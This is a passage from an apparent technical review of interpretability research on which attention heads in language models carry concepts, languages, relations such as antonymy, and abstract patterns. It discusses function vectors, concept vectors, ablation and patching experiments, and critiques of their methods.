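| Shapes | 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Shapes | 16 language heads | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Shapes | 32 random heads | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Objects | 32 gaze heads | 9.8% | not given |
| Objects | 32 heads found on this task | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Objects | 16 language heads | 0.0% | 87.6% |

The gaze heads did badly on objects. In 15.5% of cases, the model looked at the panel the other run had asked about and named what its own image showed there, so the heads were still passing on a location. A new search found 32 heads that moved the object itself. The separation of concept and language therefore held with a larger vocabulary, but which heads carried the concept depended on the kind of thing in the picture.

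### How the shape and the language become a word

The evidence suggests that the two signals do not combine as in the additive account of factual recall above. Under that account, the gaze heads would raise the scores of "circle", "cercle" and "Kreis" equally, the language heads would raise the score of every German word, and "Kreis" would score highest. But when Gandikota and colleagues converted the gaze heads' combined output into token scores, the English name of the shape always ranked first for German questions. For French questions, the English name ranked first for 84.2% of images and the Chinese name for the rest.

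The last three MLPs seem to translate the answer. When the researchers patched the language heads but held these MLPs' outputs fixed, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. Fixing the outputs of the other attention heads in the same layers made little difference, and the language still changed in 91.3% of cases. In another test, they asked questions in German, French or Chinese and added the vocabulary vector of a new English noun to the residual stream at layer 26. The model produced that noun in the language of the question 74.6% of the time. When they added the vector after the language heads had acted, the model usually gave the English word.

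Gandikota and colleagues showed that the gaze heads' output hardly depends on the language of the question. The heads' token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for the same image in two languages, compared with 0.50 for two images in the same language. They conclude that the heads return a concept and not a word. But a vector close to the English word would produce the same figures, and the noun experiment shows that the late MLPs can translate such a vector. That explanation also fits the earlier suggestion that the "French" heads control a late translation out of something like English.

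A word-list method could probably find heads like these. Their output aligns with "circle" even when the question is in German, so they should score highly on an English list of shapes but might not on a German one.

### How few heads are enough, and whether the model needs them

There is some evidence that eight gaze heads are enough for well over half the effect on the letter task. Patching the queries of the top 8 moved 68.5% of answers in the validation set, and no set of up to 256 heads moved more than 76.5%. However, these results measure how the heads find the right panel, and the paper doesn't report how the transfer of shapes between languages varies with the number of heads.

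The model can also answer correctly without the gaze heads. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads' access to the image on the letter task, 88.2% of the answers stayed correct, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also encoded the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% stayed correct.

Something similar happened with language. Setting the outputs of the 16 language heads to zero turned 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French answers into English, but no Chinese ones. To turn 90% of the Chinese answers into English, the researchers had to zero another 64 heads as well, although zeroing those 64 alone had no effect. Setting the original 16 to their average output for English, however, switched every Chinese answer. The number of heads that had to be changed to switch Chinese answers was therefore 16 or 80, depending on the intervention.

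The result also varies with model size. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a new set of 16 heads changed only the language in 93.0% of cases. In the 2-billion version, 16 heads did so in 23.7% of cases and copied the other run's word in 55.7%, so the word and its language were not separate in the smaller model.

At least for concrete concepts, a few percent of a model's heads can therefore be enough to transfer a meaning regardless of its wording, so this form of abstraction does not require a representation spread over many heads. The concepts involved were shapes, everyday objects and ordinary words, most of which a short list could cover.

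### Why this does not extend to relations and rules

Feucht and colleagues found that ablating the concept heads broke several tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and translation. All three require the meaning of the word on the list. The concept heads could supply "hot" to each task without carrying any information about what to do with it, so the antonym failure doesn't show that they represent antonymy. Ablating the function-vector heads also broke these tasks, so the model seems to need both the word's meaning and a representation of the task.

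The transfer between languages can't show whether the concept heads carry the relation as well as the word, because the two prompts used different words and languages but the same relation, translation. A better test would copy the heads' outputs from an antonym prompt about "hot" into a prompt that translates some other word into French. The model should answer "chaud" if the heads carry only the word, and "froid" if they also carry the relation.

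Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, come somewhat closer to relations. They used the concept heads' weights to transform Llama-2-7b's hidden states, then solved analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest vector was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. The transformed vectors for capitals and countries are evidently arranged in a regular way. But the researcher supplies the relation by subtracting Greece from Athens, so the result doesn't show that any head writes "capital of" as a vector of its own.

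The meaning heads that Lasnier and colleagues found may represent a relation, because the corruption broke the correspondence between a sentence and its translation but left the query sentence unchanged. The heads could represent the instruction to write something equivalent, independently of the two languages. But all the prompts had the same question-and-answer layout, so it is unclear whether the heads would represent that relation the same way in another format.

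Token induction is the closest case here to a rule. It repeats whatever followed the current token last time, and it works on any tokens. This generality comes from how the heads attend. The vector they write represents the particular token they copy, so moving that vector into another prompt would transfer the token, not the rule.

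## Relations such as antonymy: heads that represent a concept and heads that drive the answer

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Researchers can use it to look for the heads that carry a relation such as antonymy from the examples to the answer, without needing a list of the relation's words or a label for it.

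### A vector that makes a model produce opposites

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for these heads with activation patching:

1. Run the model on clean prompts, each with ten example pairs, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" may stand next to "small". The pairs no longer show a relation, and the model is less likely to answer correctly.
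3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its clean average, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A head's average indirect effect is the mean of these rises over many prompts and tasks. Todd and colleagues took the heads with the largest effects, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama-2-70B. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' clean averages for that task.

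They then gave the models a single word without any examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama-2-70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

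Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. A fixed shift could not turn every word into its opposite. If adding the vector v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would lead back to the start, so v would have to be zero. Adding the vector in the last third of the network had almost no effect, which fits their conclusion.

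### Which words a function vector contains

When Todd and colleagues converted the function vector for capital cities into token scores, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". For the antonym vector, they were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest opposition but are not the answers to any particular prompt.

To test how much these words contribute to accuracy, the researchers built new vectors that matched only the originals' scores for the top 100 tokens. The new vector for capitals gave 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. The new vector for antonyms gave 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.

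It would be easy to put this down to antonymy being more abstract. But the vector for capitalising a word fell just as far, from 70.5% to 5.7%, and capitalisation is only a change of spelling. A likelier reason is that the world's capitals fit on a list of about 200 names, whereas almost any word can be the answer to a question about opposites or capital letters. (The plural task fits less neatly, since it kept half its accuracy although any noun can have a plural.)

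A different kind of word list does work for antonymy. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) listed words that describe each of 17 tasks, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. They looked for heads that had at least one of these words among their top ten tokens on at least 10% of a task's prompts. On average, 73% of the heads they found for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. Patching in these heads' average outputs, at increased strength, recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

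Antonymy relates too many words to list, but a few words can name the relation itself, and some heads write in the directions of those names. Yang and colleagues restrict their claim to tasks with a simple verbal description, and acknowledge that they may miss heads that represent a task in some other form. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives some reason to expect such forms. Across 12 tasks and 6 models, function vectors often steered a model to the right answer even though that answer could not be decoded with the logit lens at any intermediate layer. However, Nadaf's vectors are differences between average activations, not sums of head outputs.

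### Ranking heads by which prompts they treat alike

If a function vector stands for antonymy itself, it should be much the same for an open question and a multiple-choice question about opposites. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this, and also searched directly for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For the search they used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each head, it works as follows:

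1. Run the model on all the prompts and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Compute the cosine between every two outputs. This gives a matrix with one row and one column per prompt.
3. Make a second matrix of the same size, the design matrix, with a 1 where two prompts involve the same relation and a 0 where they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of prompts once. This is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, so it is high when the pairs with the same relation have the highest cosines.

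The result is the head's selection score. Suppose there are four prompts, one open-ended and one multiple-choice for each of two relations, antonymy and translation. Head D outputs (1, 0, 0) for both antonym prompts and (0, 1, 0) for both translation prompts. The cosine between outputs is 1 for the two pairs of prompts that share a relation and 0 for the other four pairs, so Head D scores 1.

Head E writes these vectors:

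| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 10, 1) |
| Translation | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) |

The cosine is 0.98 for two prompts in the same format, 0.01 for two prompts with the same relation in different formats, and −0.01 when both differ. The same-relation pairs fall exactly in the middle of the ranking, so Head E scores 0. Yet its third coordinate separates antonyms from translation perfectly in both formats, and a later layer that used only this coordinate would get the same information from either format. A low score therefore means that the relation isn't the main influence on a head's output, but the output may still contain a format-independent representation of the relation.

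### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, word to category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause to effect ("rain" to "wet"), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They wrote each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, where the model had to give the letter of one of four options. Each of the 21 combinations of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

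The researchers ranked all the heads twice, once by average indirect effect and once by the similarity score. For each prompt, they summed the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking to get a function vector, and did the same with the second ranking to get what they call a concept vector. Unlike Todd and colleagues, they measured the indirect effect in all the formats, so the heads for the function vectors were not chosen on open-ended English alone.

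In Llama-3.1-70B, the function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, largely regardless of the relation, while vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average cosine of 0.55 between vectors from the same type of question.

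To test whether the function vectors differed only because multiple-choice answers are letters and open-ended answers are words, Opiełka and colleagues tried multiple-choice prompts that ask for the word itself. The vectors still grouped by format.

They also examined three heads that ranked in the top ten for causal effect in every format. Within the multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by relation, but the outputs for one relation were again nearly perpendicular between question types. The researchers infer that any format-independent representation in these heads is not linearly accessible. The cosines don't establish this, because Head E produces the same pattern and has a linearly accessible, format-independent representation in its third coordinate. Training a linear classifier to tell the relations apart on open-ended prompts, then testing it on multiple-choice ones,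 would show whether these heads have one too.

### Two rankings with few heads in common

The two rankings had almost no top heads in common, although the top heads of both were in similar layers. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
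|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-100 overlap is at least about three times the chance level in every model, so the two rankings are related. In the two smaller models, more than a quarter of the top 100 heads appear in both rankings. However, most heads have a causal effect close to zero, so noise may explain much of their order below the first few places. The top 20 heads are better evidence, and they differ clearly between the two rankings.

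Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B by taking head outputs from clean prompts in one format and patching them into corrupted prompts in another. In each of the six combinations, one to four of the five most effective heads were among the top five function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept-vector heads.

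The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when patched from French into English prompts, and by 0.23 when patched from multiple-choice into English prompts. Patches into multiple-choice prompts raised it by at most 0.02, so the ranking of heads is less reliable there.

The patched output helped even though the receiving prompts were open-ended. The 0.23 is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that a function-vector head represents only something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", which is how Opiełka and colleagues characterise function vectors. A head like Head E would produce this result, because a small part of its output is the same in both formats. Alternatively, the patch may help only by removing what the head had computed from the shuffled pairs. One could test between these explanations by patching an output from multiple-choice translation prompts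 into a corrupted antonym prompt. If that helps just as much, the relation in the patch was irrelevant.

### Steering "salty"

To compare what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two relations. Some of the example pairs are opposites, others are English words with their French translations, and the prompt ends with a new English word. Without intervention, the models tend to translate it. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%.

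The researchers then added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token, with separate versions made from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 |
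| French | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts thus carried both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted the bracket that opens an answer in that format. The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

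In a further test, the prompts mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors made from English prompts promoted the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"), so they don't simply favour English words. It seems that they strengthen the relation and the prompt determines the language. Function vectors made from Spanish prompts, by contrast, promoted French translations almost as much as function vectors made from French prompts did, as if they contained a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

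Across the relations, function vectors were stronger when their source matched the prompt, and concept vectors changed less when the source varied. To measure this stability, Opiełka and colleagues steered the model with a vector from a matching source and with one from a different source, then compared the resulting next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. On its own, this is weak evidence in favour of concept vectors, because a vector with no effect would have a divergence of zero. The result is informative only for relations where the concept vector also had a clear effect, as it did for "salty".

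The settings may also have put function vectors at a disadvantage. The researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength, aiming for the best average effect across formats. They report a single setting for each model, with a strength of 10 or 15. Their earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that concept vectors work best at ten times their normal size and function vectors at their normal size. Multiplying a function vector by ten also multiplies the part that encodes the bracket or the French.

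The best setting used only one head in Llama-3.1-8B, three in Qwen2.5-7B and five in each of the larger models. Evidently, a few heads can produce a vector that steers a model towards antonymy, even though it is an abstract relation.

### Whether the model needs the concept-vector heads

Concept vectors have little effect when the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 paper, adding an antonym function vector to such a prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B an accuracy of 58%, while adding a concept vector gave 2%. For the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 14%. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but can hardly introduce one.

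Patching misses the concept-vector heads partly because a prompt with shuffled answers no longer shows the relation, so a head has a high indirect effect only if it can restore the relation with almost no information from the prompt. Like any denoising of single heads, patching also misses heads that work only in combination. The model may therefore need the concept-vector heads even though their indirect effects are low.

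Averaging across tasks can also hide a head's effect. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models and found that some support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The same head could suppress the right answer in one task and support it in another. A head with strong but opposite effects on antonyms and plurals could therefore have an average effect near zero.

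Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations of the split. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept-vector heads might be backup heads for the function-vector heads. Their earlier paper showed that concept vectors can represent the right relation even when the model answers wrongly. This result fits either explanation, because the model may have detected the relation but failed to apply it, or it may not have used the concept-vector heads at all.

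Ablation could distinguish the detection account from the backup account. If the concept-vector heads detect the relation, removing them should lower accuracy on ordinary prompts and change the output of the function-vector heads. If they are a backup, removing them alone should have little effect, and removing both sets should lower accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. Opiełka and colleagues report no such test and say that they did not examine how the two sets interact. Both sets lie in similar layers, which limits how much one can feed into the other and counts somewhat against the detection account.

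### Heads for antonymy and heads for relations

Where antonymy is located thus depends on how one selects the heads. Selecting them by causal effect gives one set, and selecting them by how consistently they represent the relation gives another. Yang and colleagues identify a further set, which write words like "opposite", and distinguish them from function-vector heads. Even selecting by causal effect alone may give more than one set. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from examples and from written instructions, and found that the two kinds draw on partly overlapping sets of heads.

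A second complication affects any comparison with country names. Basile and colleagues ranked heads specifically for countries, using a list of them, whereas Opiełka and colleagues based each of their two rankings on seven relations at once. A head that served only antonymy would therefore rank low in both of the latter.

Suppose a head writes one fixed vector for antonym prompts in every format and a perpendicular one for the other six relations. It would detect antonymy perfectly, but its similarity score on the 1,050 prompts would be only 0.23, because many pairs of prompts with different relations, such as synonyms and plurals, would have a cosine of 1. A head with a separate vector for each relation would score 1. The average indirect effect is also biased against heads that specialise in one relation. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.21 for antonyms and does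 nothing for the other relations averages 0.03, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.04 for every relation.

Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest computing the similarity score for one relation at a time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) does something similar for causal effect, choosing a separate set of heads for each task. But most work follows Todd and colleagues in averaging over tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for instance, averages over 37.

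Averaging would be harmless if every relation used the same heads, and to a fair extent they do. Todd and colleagues found that the heads with large effects were fairly consistent from task to task. Yang and colleagues show that one head can serve several relations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a head in layer 16 writes in the direction of "cities" when the task is to name a capital and of "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer. A head in layer 13 writes in the direction of "opposite" for antonyms and of "multiple" for plurals, so antonymy has its own vector but shares the head. Yang and colleagues also found that related tasks have many heads in common, but that unrelated ones, such as translation, often use others.

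Comparing the five heads of a concept vector with the eight that Basile and colleagues altered for countries therefore doesn't show that relations are more localised. A fair comparison would score heads in the same way for both kinds of concept. For antonymy, one could rank heads by their effect on antonym prompts minus their average effect on prompts for other relations. Or one could score heads on how well they distinguish countries, colours, months and animals, which might well find heads that write whatever category the prompt requires.

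### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 paper also tested two relations that depend less on what words mean, "previous" and "next", each in three forms. One form used familiar sequences, such as "Monday → Tuesday" or "a → b". The other two used rows of letters or words in which a star marked a place, and the model had to name the item before or after the star.

No head scored above 0.16 for these relations, whereas the best head for translation, antonyms and categories scored 0.75. (The maximum is about 0.82 with three equally common relations and no tied cosines.) Llama-3.1-70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar sequences correctly and 62% of those about marked rows. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models have either a poor general representation of "previous" and "next" or none, though they note that their method would miss a nonlinear representation.

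The two tests were not equally hard, which weakens the apparent evidence that more abstract relations lack the compact representation that antonymy has. The antonym task is the same in English, in French and with four options. Naming the day after Monday requires the model to recall a learned sequence, while naming the letter after a star requires it to find a position in the prompt. These two tasks have less in common than two ways of asking for an opposite, even though a person may call both "next". A fairer test would keep the operation the same and vary only the symbols, for example by marking places in rows of letters, digits and unfamiliar signs.

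## Sequence patterns and logical form: heads for abstract structure

Grammars and patterns such as ABA are abstract in the sense that they are rules. They allow that kind of test because a researcher can replace every symbol while keeping the operation the same.

### A grammar in a dozen heads of T5-Base

In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find the heads that hold a rule. They had T5-Base, a small model with 432 attention heads, translate English-like sentences into logical formulas. They first trained it on sentences that followed the grammar of interest but used randomly chosen words, then fine-tuned it on sentences with the same grammar and a different vocabulary. The fine-tuning sentences had at most two levels of nesting (as in "Emma said that Noah knew that ..."), too few to learn the whole grammar from, while the test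 sentences had up to twelve.

T5-Base translated 23.1% of the nested sentences exactly with fine-tuning alone, and 88.2% with the earlier training. When the earlier training used the same words but reversed the word order in the rules for the formulas, the model translated 15.4%. The benefit therefore came from the grammar rather than from practice at a similar task.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers removed one head at a time from the fine-tuned model. They measured the change in perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every token of the right formula with certainty and rises as it does worse. A head's selection score is

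(rise in perplexity on the nested test sentences) − (rise in perplexity on the fine-tuning sentences)

The subtraction discounts heads that only store what the model learned during fine-tuning, such as the new words. About a dozen heads stood out, just under 3% of the total. Most were in the last layers of the encoder, which processes the input sentence, and the first layers of the decoder, which produces the formula.

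This score may make the grammar look more localised than it is. The fine-tuning sentences follow the same grammar, so removing a head that handles grammar at every depth raises perplexity on both sets, and the subtraction cancels much of the effect. The dozen heads may therefore be the ones that matter specifically for deep nesting. Perplexity also exaggerates large effects, because it is the exponential of the average loss per token. If perplexity starts near 1, removing a head that adds 2 to the loss raises perplexity by 6.4, while removing one that adds 0.1 raises it by 0.11. The first effect is 20 times the second in loss, but about 60 times in perplexity.

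If some heads already encode the grammar before fine-tuning, they should not need to change. To test this, An and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the weights of the 36 highest-scoring heads frozen. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.6%, whereas freezing 36 random heads gave 92.9%. Presumably, freezing the high-scoring heads protected something useful that fine-tuning would otherwise have partly overwritten.

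The test supports the idea that these heads hold reusable knowledge of the grammar, but the gain is modest. The researchers also appear to have chosen the heads using the same test sentences they used to measure the gain, which favours those heads over random ones. Because they froze 36 heads together, the test doesn't show that a dozen would have been enough.

### "Hat hat hat risk" in 17 models

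A larger and more recent experiment removed heads from models that had not been specially trained for the task. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight patterns. One of them is AAABAAA → B, so a model given "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should continue with "risk". Each prompt had three solved examples of the same pattern with other words, then a new sequence with four answer options.

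The researchers ranked each model's heads in several ways. One ranking used activation patching (or, in most models, a faster approximation of it) to find function-vector heads. Another used representational similarity to find concept-vector heads, with the patterns written in English words, German words or symbols, and with or without options. The researchers then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads.

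Llama-3.1-70B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly with all its heads. Removing the 125 heads ranked highest by patching, or 2.44% of its 5,120 heads, reduced its accuracy to below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. With 800 heads removed, it answered no questions correctly.

The model could have scored this low without losing the pattern. Pinier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right word was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A model that could no longer produce any of the four options would score 0%, even if it still ranked the right option above the other three. The 125 heads could therefore be necessary for recognising the pattern, applying it, or just giving an answer in the required form.

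The table shows the largest gap between ranked and random removal, averaged over the 17 models.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Heads most similar to human EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Heads that attend to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

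The gap is largest where removing the ranked heads has done most of its damage and removing random heads has done little. The last column therefore depends as much on how well a model tolerates random removal as on the ranked heads, and it doesn't measure how many heads a pattern needs. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, for example, had collapsed long before 12.5% of its heads were removed. The averages also include two small Qwen models that had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 25.0% and 29.5% with all their heads.

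The experiments on antonymy left open whether models need concept-vector heads at all. For patterns, these heads do seem to matter, though less than function-vector heads. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads in every model. Some of that damage may come from heads that rank highly as both types, since the two rankings shared more heads than expected by chance in the work on relations.

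The EEG ranking orders heads by how closely they resemble recordings from people who completed the same patterns. Its correlation with the patching scores averaged 0.017, so a head's resemblance to human brain activity barely predicts whether the model depends on it.

### What survives the loss of 130 heads

Some of the heads that resembled the EEG recordings attend mainly to repeated symbols, such as the As in AAABAAA. In Llama-3.1-70B, heads that attend this way also tended to have high concept scores and lie in similar layers to the concept-vector heads. Pinier and colleagues therefore tested whether these "repetition heads" supply the concept-vector heads with the pattern.

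Removing the 130 clearest repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, a net loss of 11 correct answers out of 200. After this removal, a classifier trained on the intact model's activations still identified the right pattern on every prompt from the outputs of 73 concept-vector heads in later layers.

Information about the pattern must therefore reach the later heads without the 130 repetition heads. This may be redundancy, where the repetition heads normally supply the information too and other heads can replace them, or the repetition heads may never have supplied it. Either way, a failure to identify the pattern probably doesn't explain the lost answers. The repetition heads may instead help the model find the word that completes the pattern.

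However, a classifier that is always right can't show a partial loss. It also scored 100% after the researchers removed 130 heads that attend to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, even though this lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points. A finer measure is how similarly the later heads represent the prompts with and without options. Removing the repetition heads raised this similarity slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, while removing the odd-symbol heads lowered it by 0.060. Finding out how widely the pattern is spread would require removing more heads until the classifier failed.

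The control experiments also show a problem with comparing ranked heads to random ones. Removing 25 random heads from the same layers as the repetition heads caused an average drop of 3.8 points, so an average head in those layers matters more than a repetition head. Removing 130 odd-symbol heads from roughly those layers caused a 15-point drop, but removing the 800 clearest odd-symbol heads from anywhere in the model caused a drop of only 8 points. A head's layer seems to matter more than which symbol it attends to.

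Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the random sets in the 17-model comparison were matched to the function-vector heads in number but not in layer. Part of the 42.6-point gap for function-vector heads could therefore come from their position in the network. It would be surprising if position explained most of the gap, but the comparison can't rule this out.

### Symbol-abstraction heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared heads within the same layers and proposed a mechanism by which a model applies a pattern. They studied the rules ABA and ABB in Llama-3-70B. A typical ABA prompt would contain "dog cat dog", "sun pen sun" and the unfinished "box key", so the right answer is "box". Under ABB it would be "key". The model was right 95% of the time with randomly chosen words.

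They propose that three kinds of heads work in sequence:

1. **Symbol-abstraction heads**, in early layers, attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on the position of the matching word but not the word itself. This marks the third word as an "A" or a "B".
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third words of the examples. From their marks, these heads predict that the next word should be another "A".
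3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, attend to the word that has the role of "A" in the unfinished example, here "box", and raise its score.

The causal test for the first two kinds uses a pair of prompts. In a version with one example, the ABA prompt is "dog cat dog, box key" and the ABB prompt is "cat dog dog, key box". The answer to both is "box", and the third word in both is "dog". The test copies a head's output at that third word from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the word "dog", the answer should not change. If it carries the role, the model should now repeat the second word of the unfinished example and answer "key", which is wrong for both prompts.

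To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words, so a head could change the answer only by carrying the word itself. Each test identified relatively few heads, and the three kinds of head hardly overlapped.

Yang and colleagues then removed the heads in order of their effects. For each kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. This controls for layer, but it compares the highest-scoring heads with those least likely to matter. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer baseline. The researchers used only 20 prompts for the patching and another 20 for the removal, and they don't report how many heads it took.

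The symbolic induction heads are probably function-vector heads rather than a new kind of head. Their scores correlated at 0.82 with function-vector scores on the same task, but at only 0.13 with the scores of ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens. This fits the finding that models completing longer patterns depend most on function-vector heads. It also suggests that these heads might be predicting the role of the next word.

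### Whether the heads are symbolic

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes the three stages as a learned form of variable binding, which means assigning a value such as "box" to a variable such as A. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues point out that the outputs of the symbol-abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular words.

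Two rules are also too few to show that the model has variables. The third word of an example matches either the first word or the second, so a single yes-or-no feature, "the last two words match", is enough to tell the rules apart. A head that wrote only this feature would pass the "box key" test. Variables in a programming language can do much more, such as taking part in many different rules. Testing patterns with three or four roles would help, especially if patching could move the answer to each role separately.

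Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, favour the symbolic interpretation, but their results give another reason for caution. (Webb also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB. Three of the 144 heads, all in the first layer, behaved like symbol-abstraction heads, but the models developed no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they seemed to apply the rule by gradually rotating the residual stream at the last position, so that the right word ended up in the part that determines the output. The same rule can therefore involve different heads in different models, or no particular heads in its later stages.

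In a broader test, Li and Webb added the difference between a model's average activations on ABA and ABB examples to its activations on a new prompt. In 100% of cases, the transformer's answer switched to the one the other rule would give. But the answer also switched in 100% of cases in a plain MLP, which has no attention and receives all the words at once.

They conclude that symbolic mechanisms don't require attention. The result also shows that passing this test is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model needs only a direction that distinguishes two rules and affects the answer. In the transformer, the researchers changed only the third word's activations, but an MLP has no separate activations for each word, so they had to change its whole hidden state. This makes the test easier for the MLP to pass, because the added vector can act on any part of the computation.

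Some accurate models failed this test, though, so passing it isn't trivial. When the transformer first reached 95% accuracy with a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer switched in only 5% of cases with two rules, but in 95% with ten. Li and Webb suggest that models with little variety in their training data first relied on statistics about particular words. They found that much longer training eventually produced the switch. An and colleagues saw a similar delay in T5-Base, where grammatical knowledge that transferred to new words came about 48,000 training steps after success on familiar ones. A model can therefore follow a rule correctly well before it represents the rule independently of the words.

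### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

Everyday reasoning is a harder case because its familiar words may suggest an answer that the structure of the problem doesn't support. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali", with the options "North of" and "South of". Changing the painting to a vase doesn't change the right answer, but changing "North" to "South" does.

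People are surprisingly sensitive to such irrelevant changes. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but under 1% said the same of stew.

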